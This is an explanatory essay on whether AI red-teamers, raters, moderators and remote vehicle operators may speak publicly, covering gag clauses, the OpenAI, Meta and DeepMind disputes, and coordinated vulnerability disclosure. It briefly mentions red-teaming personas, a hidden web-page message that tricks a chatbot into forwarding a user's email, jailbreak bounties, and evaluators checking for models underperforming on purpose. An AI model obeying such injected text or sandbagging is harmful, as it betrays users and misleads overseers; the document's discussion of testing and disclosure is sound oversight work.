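# Whether frontline AI overseers should be free to speak publicly about what they observe

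## Who watches AI systems at work, and what limits their speech

Frontline AI overseers test, rate, moderate or intervene in AI systems as their daily work. Some try to make a chatbot misbehave before its release. Others grade its answers, take down harmful material, or advise a driverless car that is stuck at a blocked lane. They may be employees, contractors or workers on an online platform, and most have agreed to limits on what they tell outsiders. Companies have good reason to ask for these limits, since disclosure could expose trade secrets, violate users' privacy or publicize a working method of attack. But the limits also mean that some of the most direct evidence of how AI systems fail stays with people who are not free to share it.

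People still do this work even as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI was testing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on requests that came partly from human testers trying to make it fail.

### The four groups

A red-teamer attacks or provokes an AI system to find out how it fails. The name comes from US military exercises in which some soldiers played the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical task in which the tester takes on the persona of, say, a harasser or a trafficker, invents a plan for getting the system to help, and judges how harmful the output is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) stresses that the same person plays such roles repeatedly and then documents the harm.

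Red-teamers may be permanent staff, vendors' employees, crowdworkers or volunteers. Nobody publishes a total, but for GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI drew on more than 400 external testers and experts. They put in a little over 5,000 hours, or about twelve hours each on average, so many of them can have had only a brief look. Teams inside companies tend to be small. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people working in or close to red-teaming in China. Most of those who gave a team size put it at ten or fewer, and one team consisted of four part-time interns. How easily a company can replace a red-teamer depends on the person. OpenAI's testers included 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing, who are much harder to find than interns.

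Raters score, correct or label an AI system's inputs or outputs. The Guardian's Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products for an article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One said the routine was to read a prompt and two answers, pick the answer that better fit the guidelines, and check whether it was true and cited accurate sources. Another saw the time limit fall from 30 minutes to 15, for answers of about 500 words. A third, who had no medical training, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

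These people work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, or for staffing firms beneath it. A line of suppliers between the developer and the worker is called a contractor chain, and long ones are normal. Margarida Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*.

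Estimates of the number of raters differ mostly because they count different things. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, puts the workforce behind the large general-purpose models at "likely tens of thousands". *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), an Oxford Economics study commissioned by the data-work company Scale AI, estimates that there were nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" in the United States alone in 2024. An opportunity may be a few hours of work a month, and one person may hold several.

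Raters are the easiest of the four groups to replace. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and found that they had spent a median of one year with their current employer and that 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted discontented workers, but business figures also suggest that raters are easy to replace. Workers told Bansal that GlobalLogic grew from 25 specialist "super raters" in 2023 to almost 2,000, then shrank to roughly 1,500 raters of all kinds in 2025. A client can also drop a whole vendor. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, when Appen got about 30% of its revenue from Google.

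Moderators review content that users or AI systems produce and decide what stays up. A shift can involve hours of exposure to violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and some moderators have sued their employers over post-traumatic stress. Most work for contractors. The German development agency GIZ (2026) refers to millions of data workers worldwide, concentrated in the Global South, but that figure combines moderators with annotators and transcribers. These jobs also overlap. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters in Bansal's article, took a job as a "writing analyst", began by checking Gemini's summaries of meetings, and ended up moderating the chatbot's violent and sexual output full time.

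Remote operators advise an automated vehicle from a distance, or occasionally drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its operators do not watch the cars continuously. The car sends a question, the operator answers, and the software may reject the answer. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that its operators can also take over and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has about 70 operators on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, and about half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Covering one post around the clock takes a little over four people working forty hours a week, so the whole workforce is perhaps 300. TechSpot calls at least some of them contractors. Waymo requires a driving licence, background checks,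 drug tests and a test of spatial recognition, so an operator takes longer to replace than a rater. However, Waymo already has operators on two continents and can shift work between them.

### What they see and what they miss

Overseers see individual failures as they happen, while executives are more likely to see failure rates and researchers benchmark scores. In May 2024, a user received advice from Google's AI search summaries to put glue on pizza. One rater told Bansal that the raters had seen plenty of strange output that probably never reached the public, and were not much surprised.

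They know much less about what happens next. "We had no idea where it was going," another rater said of the work. Google says ratings are one of many aggregated data points and do not directly affect its models. That may well be true, and it means that a rater who marks an answer as dangerous cannot tell whether anyone acted on it. Red-teamers can be in the same position. Two outside groups that attacked ChatGPT's connections to other software before the release of GPT-5 reported 47 findings. OpenAI listed ten as notable, fixed some before release and planned further work on others. A tester whose finding was not among the ten cannot learn why from that summary. Gillespie and colleagues write that, across the industry, it is unclear how many of the problems red-teamers find ever get fixed.

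A partial view can mislead even a careful observer. In 2025 Sawyer noticed that Gemini could repeat a racial slur if the user had typed it first, which earlier rules had forbidden. Bansal saw the new guidelines, and they supported Sawyer's account. Google replied that its hate speech policy had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added an exception for content whose public benefit outweighs the harm. Sawyer was right about the behaviour, but a rater cannot tell from the task screen whether Google had lowered its standards or had only separated quoting from generating.

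Sometimes an overseer sees both a failure and the employer's response to it. One outsourced red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that, while testing a weather forecasting system, their team broke into the back end and found that it could pause the sensors that fed the AI. Managers at first liked the team's fabricated disaster reports and thought of using them for publicity. Later they ordered the attacks to stop, and the engineers on the defending side had no way to repair the flaw. An employer would probably be more reluctant to see that response made public than the flaw itself.

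Each remote operator knows which questions came up on a shift, but no single operator could work out how often a company's cars need help overall. All seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose that figure.

### Three kinds of limit

An evaluator in Arkansas, working for a subcontractor of GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a chatbot had said ginkgo, a herbal supplement, could control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that some psychiatric drugs cause. The evaluator called the claim "completely false" and feared that users would treat themselves and put off seeing a doctor.

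A confidentiality clause, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids sharing information it defines as confidential, regardless of whether that information is true or flatters the company. If the definition covers the model's outputs, the evaluator may not repeat the ginkgo answer to anyone outside. These definitions can be broad. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), from agreements with outside evaluators, cover the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms.

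A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. Under such a clause, the evaluator could not say that the chatbot gives careless medical advice, even after getting the same answer from the public version at home.

A communication policy sets workplace rules on who may talk to the press, post online or use internal forums. It restricts where employees speak more than what they say, so an evaluator could break it by giving an interview without permission, even if they revealed nothing secret. A strict policy might also forbid warning colleagues in a company-wide chat.

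People tend to call all of these "the NDA", which causes trouble because a company can waive one and leave the others in force. The confidentiality clause extends furthest down the contractor chain. Amazon says in its promotional material that it checks whether the staff of data-work vendors on its cloud marketplace sign NDAs, but Silva found no indication that it checks their working conditions.

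### Three audiences

If the evaluator tells the employer, no secret leaves the company, and the developer can look up the prompt, identify the version of the model and ask a doctor. There seems to be no good reason to forbid this. But the employer may be a staffing firm that answers to GlobalLogic, which answers to Google, in which case the warning reaches Google only if both firms pass it on.

An authority, such as a regulator, is outside the company but can often demand records and keep them confidential. A report to an authority may also be a protected disclosure, meaning one that the law forbids punishing someone for making, depending on what it says and who receives it. An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. It may have the expertise to judge the developer's answers, but it usually cannot compel the developer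 to do anything. It may also not be free to speak. OpenAI, for example, has its outside evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish about their assessments.

A public warning could reach patients who might take the advice while the company is still deciding what to do. But the public is also the least able to check the warning. If the answer came from a test version that no customer ever used, nobody was in danger. The evaluator may also have been too sure, since the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline on the disorder rates ginkgo extract as probably useful, on limited evidence from hospital patients with schizophrenia. A doctor at the developer or a regulator could have caught that before the story reached the press. The case for going public would be much stronger if the developer had released the model and ignored repeated warnings,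 because a chatbot that prescribes without caution is dangerous even when its advice happens to be right.

### The question

A useful answer to whether overseers should be free to speak publicly must therefore specify who may disclose which information, to whom, and after what steps.

Whether an overseer should be free to speak publicly can depend almost entirely on the kind of information involved. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that defeats its safeguards against biological misuse, and requires participants to sign an NDA. Publishing a working method would give it to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A tester's complaint that the company took months to reply to a report would give an attacker very little. The speaker's role also matters, because a staff engineer who followed a fault for a year can vouch for more than a tester who spent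 twelve hours on the model. The steps taken before going public matter too. An overseer who has warned the company and waited has a stronger case than one who goes to a journalist first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

Most of what is known about such conflicts comes from disputes involving researchers at AI laboratories, above all the one in 2024 over exit agreements that put departing OpenAI employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company. Those cases are good evidence of how such clauses work and how they can silence people who are never sued, but they are weaker evidence about contract workers. A well-known researcher usually has savings, a direct employer and access to journalists. The data workers in the union's survey earned a median of $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A vendor can get rid of one of them without enforcing a contract, simply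 by no longer sending tasks, and Silva cites press reports that GlobalLogic fired workers who had complained about pay and conditions. Researchers may also be able to say what managers decided and why, while raters can usually describe only what the AI system did.

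## Reading the contract: what each clause forbids

A tester or rater usually signs more than one document. These may include an offer letter, a confidentiality agreement, a staff handbook, a platform's terms of use and, on leaving, a settlement. Any of them can limit what the person may say, and permission in one does not necessarily cancel a ban in another, so a careful person asks for all of them before signing any.

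### What counts as confidential

The broadest definitions of confidential information cover everything except what they specifically exclude. In a lawsuit that began in 2016, Google employees and a worker placed there by the staffing firm Adecco challenged an agreement that, by their account, made any information about Google's business confidential unless it was generally known. Similar wording would forbid the evaluator in Arkansas from disclosing the scoring guidelines and the time limit for each task, as well as the ginkgo answer. The company would not need to show that any of this was valuable or that disclosing it would hurt anyone.

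Some narrower definitions cover only what the company has marked as confidential, which is better for the signatory. Others cover only what a reasonable person would recognise as secret, so a rater has to guess whether a chatbot's bad answer counts.

The definition of confidential information may include the contract itself, as it does in OpenAI's agreements with its outside evaluators. Someone who signs such an agreement may be unable to explain why they are silent on a point, or how much say the company had over what they published. A phrase like "business methods" could also cover pay and working conditions, so the definition is worth checking for all three.

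### Exceptions

Most confidentiality agreements exempt information that is already public through no fault of the signatory, that the signatory already had or worked out independently, or that came lawfully from someone else. An evaluator who gets the ginkgo answer again from the public version of the chatbot can probably publish it, but probably without adding that raters had flagged it months earlier.

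These exemptions apply only to the confidentiality clause. Under a non-disparagement clause, the evaluator who posts a screenshot without comment could still have to argue about whether it was meant as criticism.

American agreements often include a notice, which federal trade secrets law encourages, that the signatory may reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The notice doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, and careless medical advice from a chatbot may well be legal. Some contracts also require the signatory to warn the company before answering a subpoena. That is reasonable for subpoenas, but if the duty also applies to voluntary reports, nobody can report to a regulator without the employer finding out, and a signatory should ask the company to remove it.

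### Duration and penalties

After a contract ends, the duty of confidentiality often lasts a few years for ordinary business information and, for trade secrets, as long as they stay secret. Readers can find the duration in the sentence listing which duties "survive" termination. Much of what a red-teamer sees loses its commercial value once the model is released, so a limit tied to the release date would often be enough. But OpenAI told applicants to its red-teaming network in 2023 that projects often stay confidential indefinitely.

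Penalties can be scattered through the document. Some contracts fix a sum for each breach, which spares the company from having to prove its losses. Others make the signatory pay the company's legal fees. A signatory may also agree in advance that any breach would cause "irreparable harm", which helps the company get an urgent court order. For platform workers, the harshest term may be a clause letting the platform close an account at any time for any reason, because the platform then never has to prove a breach.

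Many contracts also require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge, and some forbid workers from bringing claims as a group. Arbitration is usually confidential and hard to appeal, so people who later sign the same clause can seldom find out how arbitrators have ruled on it.

### Terms passed down the contractor chain

A developer's contract with its supplier normally includes a flow-down clause, which obliges the supplier to impose the secrecy terms it has accepted on everyone below it. The worker signs with the lowest firm in the chain and may never see the contract that set the terms. If the worker's agreement allows "clients" or "affiliates" to enforce it, the developer may be able to take legal action against someone it never hired.

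Permission to speak does not flow down in the same way. If Google told its staff that they could discuss a chatbot's errors, a rater employed by a subcontractor of GlobalLogic would still owe secrecy to the subcontractor. The rater would also need the subcontractor's permission, preferably in writing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units that gave them a share of its profits. Units vested once an employee had worked long enough to earn them, and they then looked like the employee's property. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars", she wrote in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. The agreement also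 forbade leavers to disclose that it existed ("Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it"), so a leaver could not easily find out what earlier leavers had done.

A new hire could easily have missed the arrangement because it depended on several documents. The equity papers gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose the units. The release that OpenAI then presented contained the non-disparagement clause. Piper reported in a second article that the company had pressed some people to sign within seven days. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, the occasional sales in which they could turn their units into cash. Since OpenAI was a private company, exclusion might have been almost as bad as losing the units.

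Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability, and wanted to stay free to say so. Refusing put at risk equity worth nearly $2 million, which Kokotajlo estimated was about 85% of the family's wealth. Signing is harder to interpret than refusing, since some employees who signed may have had nothing critical to say.

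OpenAI retreated within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and never would. He called the provision an embarrassment and claimed not to have known about it. Piper then reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. They were still bound by confidentiality. In the "Right to Warn" letter that June, Kokotajlo and others asked AI companies for much broader freedom to raise concerns.

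As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI never sued over the clause or cancelled anyone's units, so all the pressure came from the possibility that it might.

### Enforcement: Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause after the company dismissed her in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company's leaders and its dealings with China. Meta called the book false and defamatory, but rather than suing for libel, where truth would have been a defence, it took the contract to arbitration.

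Meta filed its claim a few days before publication with the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, part of the American Arbitration Association. It asked for an emergency arbitrator, who can give orders before the full tribunal is formed. On 12 March, the day after the book came out, the arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it and, as far as she could, to stop its distribution. The order also barred her from making further "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental" comments about Meta. The arbitrator's findings, which did not depend on whether the book was true, were that Meta would probably win on the contract and would suffer immediate harm if it had to wait.

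The publisher had signed nothing with Meta and kept selling the book, which became a bestseller. The dispute may have helped sales. In April, Wynn-Williams testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The order therefore did little to keep the book's contents from the public. It did more to silence Wynn-Williams, who could not give interviews or answer Meta's attacks on the book, while Meta remained free to make them. This made the disputed account harder for readers to judge, because she was the person best placed to defend or correct it.

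In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta responded that she had entered the agreement voluntarily and so far had not had to pay anything under it. Both accounts could be true, because legal bills and the prospect of a large debt can ruin someone before an arbitrator awards any damages. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that the median data worker earns $15 an hour, and at that rate $50,000 is more than a year and a half of full-time pay. A staffing firm probably wouldn't pursue such a claim, since it can simply stop sending tasks, but a rater who reads about the case may not know that.

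### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

A clause at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, bars employees from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of their lives, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many employees signed it as a condition of employment. Google did not need to threaten anyone's equity to get a signature, because employees could not start the job without one.

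The dispute grew out of the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes her objections to Google's military business, including Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel, and a classified April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Google has said that its work for Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

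The company's communication policy restricted Liguori well before the lifetime clause mattered. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She then shared news articles in internal channels, and the company removed those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language". The articles were already published, so a confidentiality clause would not have applied to them.

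She resigned on 20 October, spoke to the BBC and made the employment agreement public. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, she was in principle barred from criticising Google for life, but she did not consider stating facts to be criticism. That defence would be risky, because facts can damage a company's reputation more than opinions do, and the wording Meta enforced covered comments that were merely "detrimental". Google told the BBC that it has dedicated channels where staff can raise concerns safely, and strict rules against retaliation. If those channels work, they let employees reach the employer, but they do not help anyone who wants to warn the public.

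Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had resigned earlier that month over similar concerns. The two departures led British colleagues to check their contracts, where they found the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The Washington Post reported their protest on 3 November, after reviewing a contract and interviewing two current employees, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Wilkins recounts that dozens of people had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

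Google responded that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the terms for new hires. An executive gave UK staff the same assurance about former employees that week. Existing contracts did not change, and employees wanted the wording deleted. They argued that assurances from executives leave them uncertain about what they can say publicly, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

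They had good reason to press the point. The assurance covers only people who have left, so a current employee would have to resign before relying on it. A later executive might take a different view, and an employee who spoke publicly because of a remark made at a meeting might have to prove what was said. Deleting the clause would remove those doubts, but the researchers still wouldn't be free to discuss everything they know, because they would still have a duty to keep Google's secrets.

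Steinhorn reports that by 1 December Google was considering amending the old contracts retroactively, and credits Liguori's campaign. The campaign certainly drew attention to the clause, but the protest by current staff, the Post's article and a union drive all came within a few weeks of one another, and it is hard to tell which of them influenced Google. Liguori also says, from her own research, that no other frontier laboratory has such a restrictive clause. That may be true now, but OpenAI's old agreement lasted just as long and also put people's equity at risk.

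On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles British disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents. The vote had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn put the number of employees at 1,200.

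Winning the vote would not automatically settle the dispute over the clause. Google says the union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which projects people work on. British law limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, so Google could probably refuse to discuss non-disparagement too. A union would still be useful because its officials have not signed DeepMind's contracts and can criticise the company in public on behalf of people who have. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union has already done so, telling WIRED that management had ignored staff and minimised their problems.

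DeepMind's researchers are also hard to replace, which probably made Google more willing to listen. A rater who objected to the same clause would have much less bargaining power.

### Does an unenforced clause still silence people?

The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a DeepMind employee who told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." This is a guess about motive. The company may instead have copied the clause from an old template and kept it for years because nobody had a reason to remove it. But the clause could frighten people even if the company didn't intend it to.

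The DeepMind case offers some evidence that the clause silenced staff. Kirsch wrote in October, in a post reproduced in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts prohibit public criticism. The anonymity of the Post's two sources is weaker evidence, since current employees who criticise their employer often want anonymity even without such a clause, for fear of losing a promotion or a job. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that "being sued by Google is different". She spoke anyway. The clause may have silenced others with less conviction or more to lose, but nobody can count them.

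Economists have better data on a related clause, the noncompete, which bars an employee from joining a rival. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to compare states whose courts enforce noncompetes with states whose courts do not. In both groups of states, workers with a noncompete moved less often, and those who moved were more likely to avoid competitors. Even where the clause was unenforceable, many workers gave it as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Workers who thought a lawsuit likely were more inclined to refuse.

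The study shows a correlation, but firms that use noncompetes may differ from other firms in other ways that keep people in their jobs. Prescott and Starr's *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* looked at beliefs more directly. Workers tended to think their noncompetes were enforceable even when they were not. Telling some of them the truth made the clause matter less to their plans. That suggests ignorance is part of the problem, and that a company that does not intend to enforce a clause can undo some of the harm by telling everyone who signed it.

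Unenforceable clauses probably deter people from speaking to the press even more than from changing jobs. A competitor's offer comes with a salary that might justify some legal risk. A rater who warns the public about a chatbot usually earns nothing by it, so even a small chance of a lawsuit could keep them quiet. Such clauses therefore seem likely to silence people, although nobody has measured the effect among AI overseers.

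Companies have reasons to want non-disparagement clauses. A former insider's criticism carries weight, and the employer may be unable to answer it without revealing a trade secret or the person's disciplinary record. When a dispute ends in a settlement, both sides may prefer to stop fighting in public, and the worker can benefit if the employer promises not to disparage them to future employers. A staffing firm may also fear losing its only large client over one angry post.

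These reasons fit a severance agreement much better than a contract signed on the first day of work. Someone who settles a dispute knows what they are giving up, receives money for it and can demand the same promise in return. A new hire cannot know what they will see in five years. The company can already sue a former employee who lies about it for defamation, and can rely on the confidentiality clause if they reveal secrets. A lifetime non-disparagement clause mostly adds control over honest criticism based on public facts. Google's decision to drop its own for new hires suggests that a leading laboratory can manage without one.

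## Sorting what overseers know: what should stay secret and what need not

AI companies could give up non-disparagement clauses without losing much. Confidentiality clauses are harder to give up, because some of what overseers know could hurt people if it got out. But each of the usual reasons for secrecy justifies only part of what a typical confidentiality clause forbids, and often only for a while.

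### The case for secrecy

Red-teamers sometimes get a model to produce instructions that would help someone commit a serious crime. Publishing the conversation would give readers both the instructions and a way to get more of them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues for stronger whistleblower protection, but warns that a law protecting every public disclosure about dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce them. This is a very good reason to keep secret the prompts, the answers and anything specific enough to lead someone to them, but not the fact that the safeguards failed or how long the company took to repair them. The prompting method stops being dangerous once it no longer works on any available model, which may take a while because an attack on one chatbot often works on others. The instructions, if they work, stay dangerous even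 after every model refuses to give them.

Other weaknesses are dangerous to disclose only until the developer fixes them. If a tester finds that a hidden message on a web page can trick a chatbot into forwarding a user's email, silence protects users while the developer works on a fix. But if secrecy lasts until the fix, a company that never fixes a flaw can keep it secret indefinitely.

With trade secrets, by contrast, secrecy protects the company's investment. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, just by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. This argument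 is convincing for weights and training methods, but few raters, moderators or remote operators see either. These workers do see scoring guidelines, which a competitor could copy, so a company can fairly keep the text of those guidelines secret while it uses them.

A company would have a weak case for calling its chatbot's bad medical advice a trade secret on the grounds that customers would leave if they knew. The secret's value would come from the customers' ignorance rather than from anything the company invented, and the same argument would protect the maker of any defective product.

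Ordinary business information becomes less sensitive over time, and one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published lifts confidentiality on it after two years. But OpenAI's secrecy rule for the outputs of unreleased models also covers unreleased versions. Evaluators often test early versions that never reach the public, so their results could stay secret long after the product is on sale. Ending the secrecy when the product is released, even if the tested version never is, would solve this.

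Test questions become less useful once developers can train on them, because a high score may then reflect only memorised answers. The questions and answer key should therefore stay secret for as long as anyone uses the test, but the results need not, and samples can still be shared. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, developers give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. They also promise not to train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. So evaluators sometimes have to keep the questions secret from developers too.

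Raters may read users' conversations, and remote operators may see passengers and passers-by through a car's cameras. The people observed have a claim to privacy that the company cannot waive for them and that does not end when a contract does. Under the EU code, evaluators who come across confidential user data should collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows. A moderator can still say that many users ask a chatbot about suicide, without quoting any of them. Rare incidents are harder to describe without identifying someone. If a driverless car gets stuck on a particular street on a particular evening, the neighbours may recognise the passenger even if the operator gives no name.

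Companies also say that secrecy makes them willing to grant access. Under non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI has given some evaluators early versions of models, models with fewer safeguards, and models' written reasoning, which they could check for signs that a model was underperforming on purpose. An evaluator without that access might miss such underperformance entirely. This argument for secrecy is strong for outside evaluators, who depend on the company's goodwill, although it is uncertain how much access companies would withdraw without it. The argument is much weaker for raters, moderators and remote operators, whose work the company needs anyway. It also has no natural limit, since a company can demand silence about anything in return for access. A fair agreement would therefore limit secrecy to the particular material that the company shares.

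Finally, people speak more frankly in meetings if they trust their colleagues not to repeat what they say. That is a fair reason to keep an engineer's half-formed opinion private, but a much weaker reason to hide the meeting's decision, especially a decision to release a model with a known danger.

### How software security handles flaws

People who look for flaws in software have faced the same problem for decades. Their usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), where the finder tells the people who can fix the flaw before telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation, has passed such reports between finders and companies since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

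The finder first sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor confirms the flaw and works on a patch. If the vendor does not answer, the finder can ask an outside coordinator to step in. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's policy for reporting flaws its models find in other people's software, sets the wait before that step at 15 days. When the patch is ready or a deadline passes, the finder tells the public about the flaw. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

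CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline that stops vendors from using secrecy to avoid fixing flaws. The organisation publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though it may move the date in unusual cases. CERT/CC explains that without a responsible way to publish, people who discover flaws often feel they have to reveal them to force the vendor to act.

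AI is shortening the deadlines for disclosing software flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws, used to give vendors 90 days to repair a flaw and users 30 more to install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team would drop the extra 30 days immediately. It would publish flaws 60 days after reporting them from February 2027, and 30 days after from January 2028. She explains that AI helps attackers find the same flaws and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason for cutting the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January. For flaws that attackers are already using, the company aims for seven days.

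Vendors told Project Zero that very short deadlines could lead them to fix the flaws it reports before more dangerous ones, or to stop trying to meet the deadlines. The team is therefore shortening them in steps.

The part of this practice most useful to AI overseers is disclosing that a flaw exists without disclosing how to exploit it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw but withholds technical details, an approach Willis called "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Anthropic also publishes running totals, which show that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about one in eight. Some of the reports may be false alarms, since no outside firm checked 3,225 of them before they were sent. Even so, anyone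 can see from the totals that repairs are far behind discoveries, without learning how to exploit the flaws.

For each finding, Anthropic also publishes a hash, which is a kind of digital fingerprint. Nobody can work out the finding from its hash, but once the company publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. An overseer could use the same method to show later that they had written a warning before a product went on sale. They would need a trustworthy record of the date, such as a copy of the hash left with a lawyer. The dates in Anthropic's list come from the company's own records.

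A deadline can easily slip when whoever controls publication can extend it. Anthropic admits that it has not yet published some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago. It has given the people responsible for the software another 30 days, though this may be considerate to volunteers with too many reports to handle. In one version of the rules for its own bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its systems, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing. The rules include no deadline for that confirmation.

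Most overseers are in a weaker position than these researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in a program they use at home usually owes the vendor no secrecy. They can choose whether to wait before disclosing it, but an overseer under a confidentiality clause may have to wait as long as the company likes.

### Sorting the information

These policies set similar deadlines. The EU code allows a developer to delay an evaluator's findings for 30 business days, or six weeks, in ordinary cases. CERT/CC waits 45 days, and Anthropic will wait 30 or 45. About six weeks is therefore a reasonable default wait for an AI failure that someone could exploit. The entries below are based on the reasons for secrecy, and a particular contract or law may be stricter.

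| Information | Who may know at once | When the reason for secrecy lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Method of an attack | The developer, an authority that can store it safely, and other developers whose models it defeats | When it no longer works on any widely used model; never for usable instructions for serious harm |
| Existence of a failure | The developer and authorities | On repair, or after about six weeks without one; for an unreleased product, not before release |
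| Frequency of failures | The developer, authorities and outside evaluators | When the product goes on sale |
| User data | Only people who need it to repair or investigate the failure | When the user agrees, or when nobody could recognise the user |
| Working conditions | Anyone | No reason applies in the first place |
| How management responded | Senior managers and authorities | When the failure itself becomes public |
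| Test questions and answers | The people who run or check the test | When nobody uses the test any more |
| Weights and training methods | People the developer has authorised, and officials to whom the law allows a confidential report | When competitors know them anyway |

The six-week wait matters most for failures that an attacker could use. Nobody could do much harm to others with the chatbot's claim that ginkgo controls a movement disorder, so the only reason to wait is to let the developer check it. A few days might be enough for that.

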